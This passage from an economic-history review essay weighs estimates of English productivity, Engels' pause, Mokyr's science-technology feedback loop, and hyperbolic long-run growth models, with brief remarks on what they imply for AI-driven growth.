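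### Unfree labour, working days and medieval rents

The wage equation assumes that workers earned what they added to output. If employers always underpaid by the same proportion, φ would absorb the gap and the growth estimates would not change. But if workers gradually became freer to bargain, their wages would rise independently of productivity, and the estimates of productivity growth would wrongly include that rise.

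Robinson calls competitive wages a "VERY strong assumption" for a country with open fields, commons and copyholders (tenants who held land by the custom of the manor), and cites women's wages after the Black Death as evidence against it. Bouscasse and colleagues expect the bias from this assumption to be small as long as the labour market changed slowly, but the productivity growth they are measuring was also slow. If, in 1600, employers paid workers 80% of what their work added to output, and by 1800 paid them all of it, this change alone would look like productivity growth of about 0.9% a decade, over two-fifths of their estimate.

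A longer working year would instead bias the estimates of productivity growth downward. Using Humphries and Weisdorf's disputed figures for days worked, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew 3% a decade in 1600–1800 and 6% a decade after 1810. More days worked on the same land should have pushed daily wages down, so it takes more productivity growth to explain why wages held up. The same correction lowers estimates of productivity growth based on the national accounts.

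In Clark's own series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. Clark measures productivity growth as a weighted average of changes in real wages, rents and the return on capital, reasoning that if every input earns more, the economy must be producing more from them.

Part of the gap comes from an error in Clark's 2010 series, which created a false drop of about 22% in the 1540s and which he corrected in 2016. Much of the rest comes from how he weighted the inputs and from land rents. Clark uses recorded rents for the Middle Ages, but they are hard to interpret because feudal tenants owed their lords more than a market rent. His 2010 series falls by 32% between 1250 and 1500, while his 2016 series rises by 45%. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating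 rents before 1760 within their model. That is reasonable with such poor records, but it means the records can't be used to test the model.

### What rents reveal after 1760

From 1760, better figures for rents and capital make it possible to estimate how α changes over time. If α is constant, total rent and total wages must grow at the same rate. If the workforce triples and the real wage rises by a third, the total wage bill quadruples. With constant α, rent would quadruple too, because each acre has far more labour working on it. If rent instead rises by less than 40%, land must have become much less important relative to labour.

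Labour and capital grew very fast after 1760, while rents rose only modestly. In Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, the land elasticity of output must fall from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860 to fit both facts. Over the same period, the capital elasticity rises from 0.23 to 0.35 and the labour elasticity from 0.23 to 0.36.

A lower land elasticity makes population growth less harmful to wages. When the population doubles, each worker at first has half as much land and half as much equipment. Investors then add equipment until its return is back to normal, which reverses some of the fall in wages. After this adjustment, the slope of the wage curve is α/(1 − β), where α is the land elasticity and β is the capital elasticity.

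| | 1760 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Land elasticity (α) | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Capital elasticity (β) | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Slope, α/(1 − β) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Fall in wages if the population doubles | 38% | 27% |

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, about 10.4% a decade. Wages fall unless productivity grows at least α times as fast as the population. That means more than 5% a decade if α is 0.54, and about 3% if it is 0.29. Wages rose after 1800, which requires still more productivity growth. This is why the model requires productivity growth of 16% a decade if the elasticities never change, but only 5% if they do.

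The economy grew just as fast in both versions. As Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge, whether to call the difference productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. The distinction still affects what we can learn from the period. If productivity grew by 16% a decade, English inventors and managers had suddenly become several times better at improving production. If it grew by 5%, much of the acceleration came from easing the constraint that land placed on production. A similar question arises about AI, with human labour as the constraint instead of land.

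### How population growth became a weaker brake

How quickly population growth undoes a rise in wages depends on the land elasticity and on how strongly population growth responds to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate this response, which they call γ, at 0.09 when they allow for changes in the number of days worked. This means that doubling incomes adds about 6 percentage points to population growth per decade.

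If productivity keeps growing at a rate μ, wages do not return to subsistence. They settle where population growth just cancels the gains from productivity, at a level given by

long-run w = constant + μ/(αγ)

If the land elasticity is 0.49, its pre-industrial value in this version of the model, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the real wage. If it is 0.22, its 1860 value, growth of 6% a decade eventually raises the wage eighteenfold. These increases take centuries because population responds slowly. Before 1760, England would have needed about 115 years to recover half the population lost in a plague.

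Wages in a Malthusian economy can therefore rise for generations, as they did in the earlier booms in Holland and China, and then slowly fall back if productivity stops growing. England was in a much stronger position by 1860, because its economy was heading towards a wage more than five times the actual one, even if families had kept responding to income as before.

The strength of this brake is uncertain. Under the assumption that the number of working days never changed, the estimate of γ is only 0.03, with a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.12, so the population may not have responded to income at all.

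### Steam, coal and imported crops

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the falling land elasticity mainly to the steam engine, which let coal replace the work of people and animals that had to eat. This is a modern version of Wrigley's argument. But their equations do not include coal or engines. The equations show that rents lagged behind wages, which would also have happened with any other change that raised output without using more English land.

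Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, which they reproduce, are hard to square with an emphasis on steam.

| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy (petajoules) | 65 | 169 | 231 | 517 | 1,835 |
| Share from coal | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Coal supplied half of all energy in 1700, before Newcomen built an engine, and most coal was still used for heating in 1800. Coal as a whole therefore explains the economy's declining dependence on land better than steam does, at least until well into the nineteenth century. Trade may have contributed too. Lancashire's cotton was grown on American land, so a larger cotton industry raised British wages and profits without raising British land rents.

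The model may also date the decline in land's importance too late. It holds the land elasticity constant until the 1760s because the figures for capital only begin then, but coal overtook firewood early in the seventeenth century, and men left farming in large numbers between 1600 and 1740. If land was already becoming less important, some of the 2% a decade counted as productivity growth before 1800 was structural change too.

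The level of the land elasticity is also open to question. In a competitive economy like the one the model describes, it should equal landowners' share of income. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, puts that share at 22% in 1770 and 10% in 1860. The share fell by a similar proportion to the elasticity, but from a starting point less than half as high.

Bouscasse and colleagues note that the wage slope and the land share can differ if workers are a poor substitute for land. With a plausible degree of substitution, their Black Death slope of 0.70 implies a land share of 46%, still twice Allen's. If Allen's shares were the elasticities, doubling the population would cut wages by only 16% in 1770 and 10% in 1860, and the change between those dates would explain much less of the acceleration.

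With Allen's 1770 shares, halving the population would raise wages by about 18%, which is too little to explain the 161% rise in real wages between 1270 and 1440. Both sets of figures could be roughly right if land mattered much more in 1350 than in 1770. In that case, the economy would have started to depend less on land long before the Industrial Revolution.

In Allen's growth accounts, which give land a weight of only 15%, productivity grew by 0.69% a year in 1800–30 and 0.94% in 1830–60. The average is about 8% a decade, between Bouscasse and colleagues' figures of 5% and 16%. They argue convincingly that structural change explains part of the acceleration, but how much it explains depends heavily on a slope estimated from fourteenth-century data.

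### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English workers who stayed poor while industry made its owners rich. Economic historians use the term Engels' pause for the decades of early industrialisation when output per head rose but real wages hardly did. Allen reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%.

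Bouscasse and colleagues explain the pause by population growth. At the 1760 land elasticity, productivity growth of 2% a decade keeps wages from falling only if the population grows by less than 3.7% a decade, and England's population soon grew much faster. At the 1860 elasticity, with productivity growth of 5% a decade, wages can avoid falling even if the population grows by 17% a decade. On this account, wages began to rise because land mattered less and productivity grew faster, although the population was still growing quickly.

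Allen's explanation centres on capital. In his model, machines and workers are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. New technology makes each worker more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers. This larger effective workforce needs more equipment, buildings and housing, so capital becomes scarce and its owners earn more. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. The idea that new technology mainly rewards owners of capital has since become prominent in debates about automation and AI.

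The high profits eventually ended the pause. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose with profits. By the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

Population growth is also essential to Allen's explanation. When he runs his model without it, the pause disappears, because the economy no longer has to equip and house so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so he concludes that population growth alone was not enough to cause the pause. His model also produces no pause without faster productivity growth, because output doesn't grow.

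The two accounts disagree about who gained. In Allen's figures, capital's share of income rises from 10% in 1770 to 32% in 1860, while labour's falls from 68% to 58%. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the importance of capital and labour rises almost equally, at the expense of land. This difference comes partly from how they measure the return on capital. Bouscasse and colleagues use the yields on farmland and on loans secured by property. Allen subtracts wages and rents from total output and treats the rest as profit. He rejects interest rates because the law restricted them, and cites evidence that one London bank rationed its loans instead of charging more.

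Any error in Allen's figures for output, wages or rents also distorts his estimate of profits. He cites business records showing returns of 9–13% in cotton around 1800 and 12–16% in wool in the 1850s. These returns confirm that profits were well above interest rates, but they come from different industries, so they are weak evidence that profits doubled.

The two studies also place the pause in different decades. Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's wage estimates, in which wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 and then rose sharply. In Allen's figures, wages grew by 0.39% a year from 1760 to 1800, faster than output per worker, and did not grow from 1800 to 1830. Population growth may therefore explain weak wages in the eighteenth century, while scarce capital may explain weak wages in the early nineteenth. But if Clark's estimates are right for the years after 1800, Allen has much less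 of a pause to explain. Allen argues that Clark's price index is flawed, and that even Clark's wages lag behind output for part of the period.

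## Patents, books and skilled trades: evidence of a feedback loop in knowledge

Steam power and coal mining reinforced each other, but mining hardly became more productive and steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that growth lasted because of a different feedback loop. In his account, people who studied nature and people who made things began to learn from each other in the eighteenth century, and each group's progress made it easier for the other to advance.

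### Knowing that something works and knowing why

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge describes how nature works and includes simple observations as well as scientific laws. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe, a drawing or the proportions of a pump.

The suction pump shows how theory and practice can help each other. Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a pump could suck water up to any height. In practice, pumps could not raise water more than about 10 metres. In the 1640s the Italian natural philosopher Evangelista Torricelli explained that the weight of the atmosphere pushes the water up and can support a column only about that high. Atmospheric pressure, nearly 15 lb per square inch, later drove the piston in Newcomen's engine. It is uncertain how much of the theory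 Newcomen knew.

Medieval Europe had important inventions too, including the heavy plough, the windmill and the mechanical clock. Each spread, but improvements soon stopped. Mokyr argues that craftsmen knew their devices worked but not why, so they could not tell which changes were worth trying. Some spent years on perpetual motion or on turning other metals into gold. It is also harder to persuade people to adopt a method when no one can explain why it works. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died if doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why, which may have delayed the adoption of handwashing.

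Mokyr argues that to sustain growth, a country also needs artisans who can turn a design into a working product and institutions that stop established interests from blocking new methods.

In October 2025 Mokyr received half of the Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their mathematical theory of creative destruction, in which firms profit from an innovation until a better one displaces it. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) credits Mokyr with describing a self-generating process in which science and its applications reinforce each other. His evidence came from historical cases, and it is hard to know how typical they were.

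### Measuring the loop in book titles and patents

*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) is the first statistical test of Mokyr's theory. It uses 285,985 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, mostly in England, and short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. English title pages then averaged about 55 words and worked much like abstracts.

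He classed encyclopedias and works on applied physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry as propositional. He classed technical manuals, patents, and works on navigation and scientific instruments as prescriptive. He left out medicine and the other life sciences. The two groups contain about 11,000 titles, so the main test uses only a small part of the catalogue.

There are no citations to show who borrowed from whom, so Koschnick used a language model to compare meanings. The model turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, and titles with similar meanings get similar lists. He chose a model trained largely on old texts, because a modern one might not recognise that "fire engine" once meant a steam engine. He then calculated two scores for each title:

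- innovation = similarity to titles in its field over the next 20 years ÷ similarity to earlier titles in its field
- spillover received = similarity to recent titles of the other kind ÷ the similarity of comparable titles in its own field to those same works

Each comparison uses only the 20 closest matches. If a manual on water wheels has an average similarity of 0.66 to later technical works and 0.60 to earlier ones, its innovation score is 0.66 divided by 0.60, or 1.1, which means that later works in its field were more like it than earlier ones were.

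Koschnick then asked whether titles that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were more innovative than others from the same field and year. The table shows how much higher the innovation score was when the spillover score was twice as high.

| Years | Science to technology | Technology to science |
|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | negative | about zero |
| 1720–39 | changing sign | about zero |
| 1740–59 | 9% | 10% |
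| 1760–79 | 11% | 8% |

The series stops in 1779 because calculating the innovation score requires twenty years of later titles. The early negative results may reflect bad theory. For example, before Galileo showed in 1638 that strength does not increase in proportion to size, builders who scaled up a bridge or ship risked structural failure. Some early titles also described schemes that could never have made a profit, such as melting metal with a burning glass.

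The effects after 1740 are modest. Practical works by Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, had spillover scores about 9% higher than those by other authors. At the rate for 1760–79, this difference corresponds to an innovation score about 1.2% higher.

For patents alone, Koschnick found no relationship between spillovers and innovation until 1760. In 1760–79, a doubling of the spillover score was associated with an innovation score about 9% higher. The relationship was strongest in industries such as engines, metallurgy, mining, glass and pottery, and he found no significant effect in textiles. Econlib's biography of Mokyr cites the spinning jenny as an invention that did not rest on scientific principles. The knowledge loop is therefore weakest in textiles, where productivity grew fastest.

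### Placebo tests and the limits of text similarity

Titles in every field might have grown more alike between 1640 and 1779 because writing styles changed. To check this, Koschnick repeated the test with spillovers from subjects that should not have helped inventors. Spillovers from poetry, drama, prophecies and similar subjects showed no upward trend, nor did those from subjects closer to the ones in the original test, such as philosophy and law.

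He then tried all 44 other subjects in the catalogue. None had a larger effect than the real spillovers in 1760–79. In 1740–59 only medicine did, in its effect on scientific titles, and this hardly counts as a failure because medicine is also knowledge about nature. The results after 1740 held up when he had a language model rewrite the titles in a plain style, replacing over half the words.

These tests make it unlikely that fashions in wording produced the pattern, but they cannot prove that borrowing from science made an invention better. An able author might read widely and write influential books, even if the reading did nothing to improve the books. Koschnick describes the results as associations.

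Similarity to later titles is also a rough measure of innovation. One of the twenty highest-scoring titles in applied physics attacks another man's theories, and it probably scored well because those theories were influential. The innovation score's correlation with citations is 0.25 for modern patents but 0.02 for patents from 1720 to 1799, partly because citations from that period are rare. Inventions that their makers kept secret are missing from the data.

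Mokyr calls a loop positive if growth in one kind of knowledge makes the other more productive. A self-sustaining loop requires more, because each round must produce at least as much growth as the last. In Koschnick's estimates for 1760–79, a 1% higher spillover score is associated with 0.15% more innovation in technology and 0.11% more in science. Multiplying the two gives a gain of less than 0.02% after a full round. This isn't an estimate of the loop's strength, because the scores measure resemblance between titles instead of amounts of knowledge. Even so, it illustrates why two positive effects are not enough to show that knowledge could sustain its own growth.

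The timing of the feedback loop fits Mokyr's theory better than it fits the growth figures. If productivity began to rise around 1600, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, a loop that turned positive around 1740 cannot have started the rise. Output per head did not grow by more than 1% a year until after 1830. New methods can take decades to spread, but other causes could easily have contributed over those ninety years.

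### Mechanics, toolmakers and the English counties

Good theory was not enough for a country to industrialise first. In 1790 the best textbook on machinery was French, and its chapter on steam engines was better than anything in English. In his 2019 lecture *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, Mokyr argued that Britain's advantage lay in its engineers, instrument makers and millwrights, who put inventors' designs into practice.

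Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, tested this idea by trying to explain why the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 differed across the 41 counties of England. No survey recorded skills in the eighteenth century, so they used the 1851 census to count men aged 60 and over who had worked as mechanics or toolmakers, grouped by county of birth. Most of these men had started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

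This measure of skill, together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, explained about 70% of the variation between counties. A county with 10% more of these skilled men had a textile share about 21% higher, while one with 10% higher wages had a share about 44% lower. Literacy, local banks and distance from coal explained almost nothing. As a check, Kelly and colleagues ran the same analysis on trades where technology had barely changed, such as shoemaking and woodworking, and found that skill and low wages had little effect. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) reached the same main conclusions in the published version.

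The result for literacy suggests that workers learned the relevant skills from a master, not at school. Two facts help explain the result for coal. At most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton was spun with steam power in 1800, so a mill had little reason to be near a pit. Ships and boats also carried coal to hundreds of places in England, so access to coal varied much less between counties than across the parts of Europe that Fernihough and O'Rourke studied.

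Kelly and colleagues nonetheless consider coal important as a source of heat. Metalworking takes a lot of fuel, and towns with suitable coal had specialised in it for centuries. Lancashire's watchmaking trade grew up around a seam of low-sulphur coal that was good for smelting brass, and its craftsmen later cut gears for spinning machines. Birmingham's metalworkers helped Newcomen make his pump valves and later worked on Watt's engines. Nearby coal was necessary for the metal industries, though not sufficient. Cheap coal may therefore have contributed to growth by training metalworkers long before it powered many machines.

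The study's main weakness is that the men in the census learned their trades more than twenty years after Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford, so new textile mills could have attracted and trained the mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues predicted each county's skills from the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices in the mid-eighteenth century, expecting fees to be lower where skilled masters were plentiful. *The Last Crusade*, a review of the published study, objects that the number of masters could itself have depended on local industry or trade. It also points out that comparing English counties cannot show why Britain industrialised before France.

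Also, with only forty-one counties, several explanations can fit the data. A 2015 draft of *Roots of the Industrial Revolution*, by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, likewise found little role for coal but put more weight on counties having many small farms.

### Did demand and prices steer invention?

The rival view is that inventors respond to what pays. In Cornwall, for example, where coal was expensive, engineers built the most efficient engines. Allen's argument about high wages and cheap coal is one version of this view, and the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson offer another. *The Last Crusade* summarises their case that overseas commerce, including the slave trade and cotton, came first, and that skill was largely a result of growth. Trade brought raw materials and capital to the areas around Liverpool and Bristol, and the industries that grew there needed skilled artisans.

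Mokyr accepts that prices may influence which inventions people pursue, but not that they affect the overall pace of invention. He cites a finding that only 3.7% of British patentees said their aim was to save labour. This is weak evidence, since patentees had good reason not to say that their machines would put people out of work, and a machine can save labour whatever its inventor intended.

French steel is better evidence that demand alone was not enough. French governments wanted steel and files as good as Britain's, and paid for repeated attempts to make them throughout the eighteenth century. The attempts failed because France lacked workers who knew how to manage the furnaces. But demand also guided science. The balance spring, which made accurate watches possible, was developed in the search for a clock that would keep time at sea.

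Koschnick's test cannot show how much of the overall rise in invention came from wars, trade or prices, because it deliberately removes much of the effect of demand. He checks that his results hold when he compares titles only within the same field and year. This makes the evidence for spillovers cleaner, since a naval war, for example, might increase interest in both navigation manuals and astronomical tables.

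Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two accounts:

- **Sudden price changes.** If a war or a new canal changed the price of coal or cotton in one district, inventors there should have responded, even if their access to knowledge stayed the same.
- **Sudden changes in access to knowledge.** A new library or scientific society should have increased invention where prices had not changed, provided that its location did not depend on local industry.
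- **Skills before 1760.** Apprenticeship records from before the first cotton mills would show whether mechanics or mills came first.
- **Comparisons with other countries.** Similar counts of mechanics in France and the Netherlands would test whether Britain really had more of them. Book titles are less promising, because French and German publishers did not print long summaries on their title pages.

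### A loop through fuel and a loop through ideas

The two loops have different limits. Mining uses up coal, and raising more of it takes more workers and engines. Every workshop in the country can use the same design at once without using it up. A loop through ideas is more likely to slow down because useful discoveries become harder to make, experiments take time, or too few people can turn a discovery into a working machine.

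British coal output peaked in 1913, but incomes kept rising. According to the Nobel Prize account, growth in the United Kingdom has averaged around 1.5% a year over the past two centuries. Coal may have been essential at the start, but the coal loop cannot have sustained growth for so long. Knowledge is a better candidate, although growth over those two centuries was fairly steady and did not continually accelerate.

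For AI, a fuel-like loop would be machines building more machines and power plants, limited by materials, energy and construction time. Automated AI research would be closer to Mokyr's loop. The Nobel Prize account suggests that AI could strengthen the feedback between the two kinds of knowledge. But Britain also needed mechanics who could make the designs work, so faster research would speed up growth much less if testing and building remained slow.

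## Long-run growth curves: whether history predicts another acceleration

Any number of people can use the same design, so a larger population produces more inventions without making each one less valuable. If better methods also feed more people, then ideas and population increase each other. Some researchers think this loop has been speeding up growth for at least ten thousand years. They see the Industrial Revolution as part of a long growth curve that points to another acceleration this century. Others see it as a single jump, which provides much less basis for a forecast.

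### Kremer's population loop

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined Malthus's limit on population with a simple rule about invention. In the simplest version, land is fixed and output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is about two-thirds.

1. Output per head is A ÷ p^(1−α), which falls as the population grows. People multiply until it is back at the level that just keeps their numbers steady, so the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
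2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology therefore grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
3. Putting the two together, the population grows at a rate of p × g/(1−α).

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, all the later ones together take another 1,000. Output per head stays flat, so total output accelerates along with the population.

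Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. Across the whole series, the yearly population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people. The table compares some of his figures with the growth rates this relationship would predict.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year | Growth according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
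| 4000–3000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1–200 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1700–50 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1800–50 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900–20 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960–70 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980–90 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule fits well from 1700 to the 1960s but badly for the ancient world. In 4000 BC, the population of seven million was growing nearly twenty times as fast as the rule implies. Four thousand years later, there were 24 times as many people, but growth was no faster. Kremer found signs of a break around 200 BC and suggests that the settlement of new land may explain the faster early growth. He also argues, correctly, that errors in such tiny growth rates hardly affect the regression. But this also means that the early figures contribute little to the good fit, which comes mostly from the last few centuries.

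His other test does not depend on the shape of the curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's people lacked even the boomerang, and those of Flinders Island had died out. The ranking of technology matched the ranking of land area, which would happen by chance one time in 120.

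This is good evidence that population matters, but it comes from only five regions, which also differed in climate and soil. The model predicts the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To match the Old World's density, Kremer had to make the loop about six times as strong as in his regression, and the model still predicted less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density.

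### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but in his fuller version it takes time. As technological progress speeds up, population growth can't keep pace, so output per head starts to rise. At first, better-fed families have more surviving children, which further speeds up the feedback loop between population and technology. But beyond some level of income, parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Extra output then makes people richer instead of increasing the population, which breaks the loop.

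Projections that ignore this can produce impossible results. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and concluded, partly as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's rule gives a similar date. Starting from the 3.02 billion people of 1960, it reaches 6 billion in about 1992, 12 billion in 2007 and infinity in 2023.

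Von Foerster's forecast of hyperbolic population growth was at first more accurate than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low, according to an assessment by the economist Javier Birchenall reported in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The forecast failed later, as population growth slowed. The United Nations now expects about 10 billion people in 2100. Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BC extrapolating from the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

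The theory still predicts how fast technology grows after the break. Kremer also considered a more general rule, taken from the economist Charles Jones, in which technology increases each year by g × p^ψ × A^φ, where p is population, A is the level of technology and g is a constant. The exponent ψ measures how much a larger population adds to research, and φ measures how much existing technology adds. If φ is below 1 and the population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at ψn/(1 − φ). Kremer chose values that fit both the ancient acceleration and modern growth, 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ. With these values, technology eventually grows twice as fast as the population, so 1% population growth supports 2% technological growth. If the population is constant, the percentage growth rate of technology falls towards zero.

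The theory that best explains the long acceleration in growth therefore now implies a slowdown, unless something other than births increases the amount of research. The case for AI-driven growth is that AI systems could increase it.

### Roodman's fit to world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a curve to the total output of the world instead of its population. Leaving out its technical form, his model is

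growth rate = s × y^B + δ + a random shock

where y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. The random shocks stand for events such as epidemics, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the world economy raises its growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. The median date for infinite output is 2047 in his preferred version of the model, and 2041 and 2060 in two others. The model puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10^69.

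Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks output might rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. When he lets the economy use up natural resources in the model, explosive growth can turn into collapse.

The Industrial Revolution hardly stands out on this curve. When Roodman plots output against the time remaining until 2050 on logarithmic scales, the historical data fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become "gentle undulations". Most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) found much the same on a graph of output against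 doubling time, though it describes its analysis as very crude. But Roodman fitted B and s to data that include the Industrial Revolution, so the close fit doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it from earlier figures.

The curve fits the recent past less well. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year. Without the random shocks and δ, a curve with a B of 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 should already have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, and by almost 9% in 2026. Actual growth was below the projected rate from the start because the projection depends on the level of output in 2019 and doesn't account for how slowly output had been growing. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a critique by one of Roodman's colleagues, the model gives a 50% chance that yearly growth will reach 30% by 2043.

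Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard models, growth accelerates if technology, capital and population all respond to output, and it stays constant only if the modeller assumes a constant rate. American output per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He thinks this steady growth could be a temporary departure from the long-run curve.

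His colleague's critique points out that models with diminishing returns to research explain both the earlier acceleration and its absence since 1880. In these models, growth accelerates while rising output increases the population. Once it stops doing that, the population must keep growing just to hold the growth rate constant. Someone can therefore accept that growth was hyperbolic for millennia and still expect no explosion.

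### Hanson's separate phases

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a series of phases, each with its own constant growth rate. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he now puts the human economy's doubling time at about 250,000 years under foraging, 1,000 years under farming and 20 years under industry. Foraging and farming each lasted about eight doublings, and industry has had about seven so far. If the pattern holds, a new phase should begin within roughly the next century, with a doubling time of a month or less. The 2000 paper's estimate of that doubling time was about two weeks or less, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

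An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year. The prediction of monthly doubling rests on very few observations. Growth was 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, but only 50 times faster under industry than under farming. Dividing the current doubling time of 20 years by 250 gives a month, while dividing it by 50 gives nearly five months. Hanson also includes two phases from before there were people, in which genomes doubled in size every 400 million years and brains every 35 million. That step was only elevenfold, and the same step today would give a doubling time of almost two years, which is still growth of about 50% a year. Because these results vary so widely, the sequence is a poor guide to how fast a new phase would be. It also mixes sizes of genomes and brains with sizes of economies, and no theory connects them.

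Cold Takes concedes that there is no strong reason for phases to follow a regular pattern, but argues that the choice between Roodman's curve and Hanson's phases matters less than it seems, because both make another acceleration this century plausible. This is right but incomplete. Roodman's curve includes a mechanism, the population loop, which can be tested and has visibly stopped. Hanson's phases only count earlier jumps and don't explain what would start another.

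Hanson no longer expects the next growth phase to begin before industrial society declines. He thinks falling fertility will shrink the population and slow innovation even more, so that much of modern industrial life is lost before people can build machines able to do nearly all human jobs. Industry would then have to rise a second time. He cites Song China and ancient Greece as earlier false starts.

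### Guesses in the ancient data

Both kinds of extrapolation use nearly the same early figures, so agreement between the studies is weak confirmation of their results. Kremer used Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of world population history for most dates between 10,000 BC and 1900. The economist Brad De Long built his output series on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used De Long's series. Roodman went back to McEvedy and Jones for population and took income mainly from Angus Maddison. Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

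The income figures rest on even less evidence. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a head for 10,000 BC and filled the gaps between Maddison's estimates before 1500 by supposing that income rose with population. As he notes, this makes world income per head fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. The more reliable series he found, including recent archaeological ones, conflicted at least weakly with hyperbolic growth. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation.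 Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but in his view a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

In a related criticism in 2023, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane called many of McEvedy and Jones's figures little more than guesses and objected that they often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If they did, a researcher who uses their figures to study how population and the economy affect each other will partly recover what McEvedy and Jones already believed.

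An error in a single population estimate can make early growth appear to accelerate. On Kremer's figures, the world's population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears. That 50% difference is well within the uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% that Roodman uses for that date.

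Roodman tested for such errors by shrinking or enlarging all the early figures together, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median date moved only from 2047 to 2050 or 2043. This suggests that errors that grow steadily with age matter little, but the test doesn't cover a large error in the figure for a single date.

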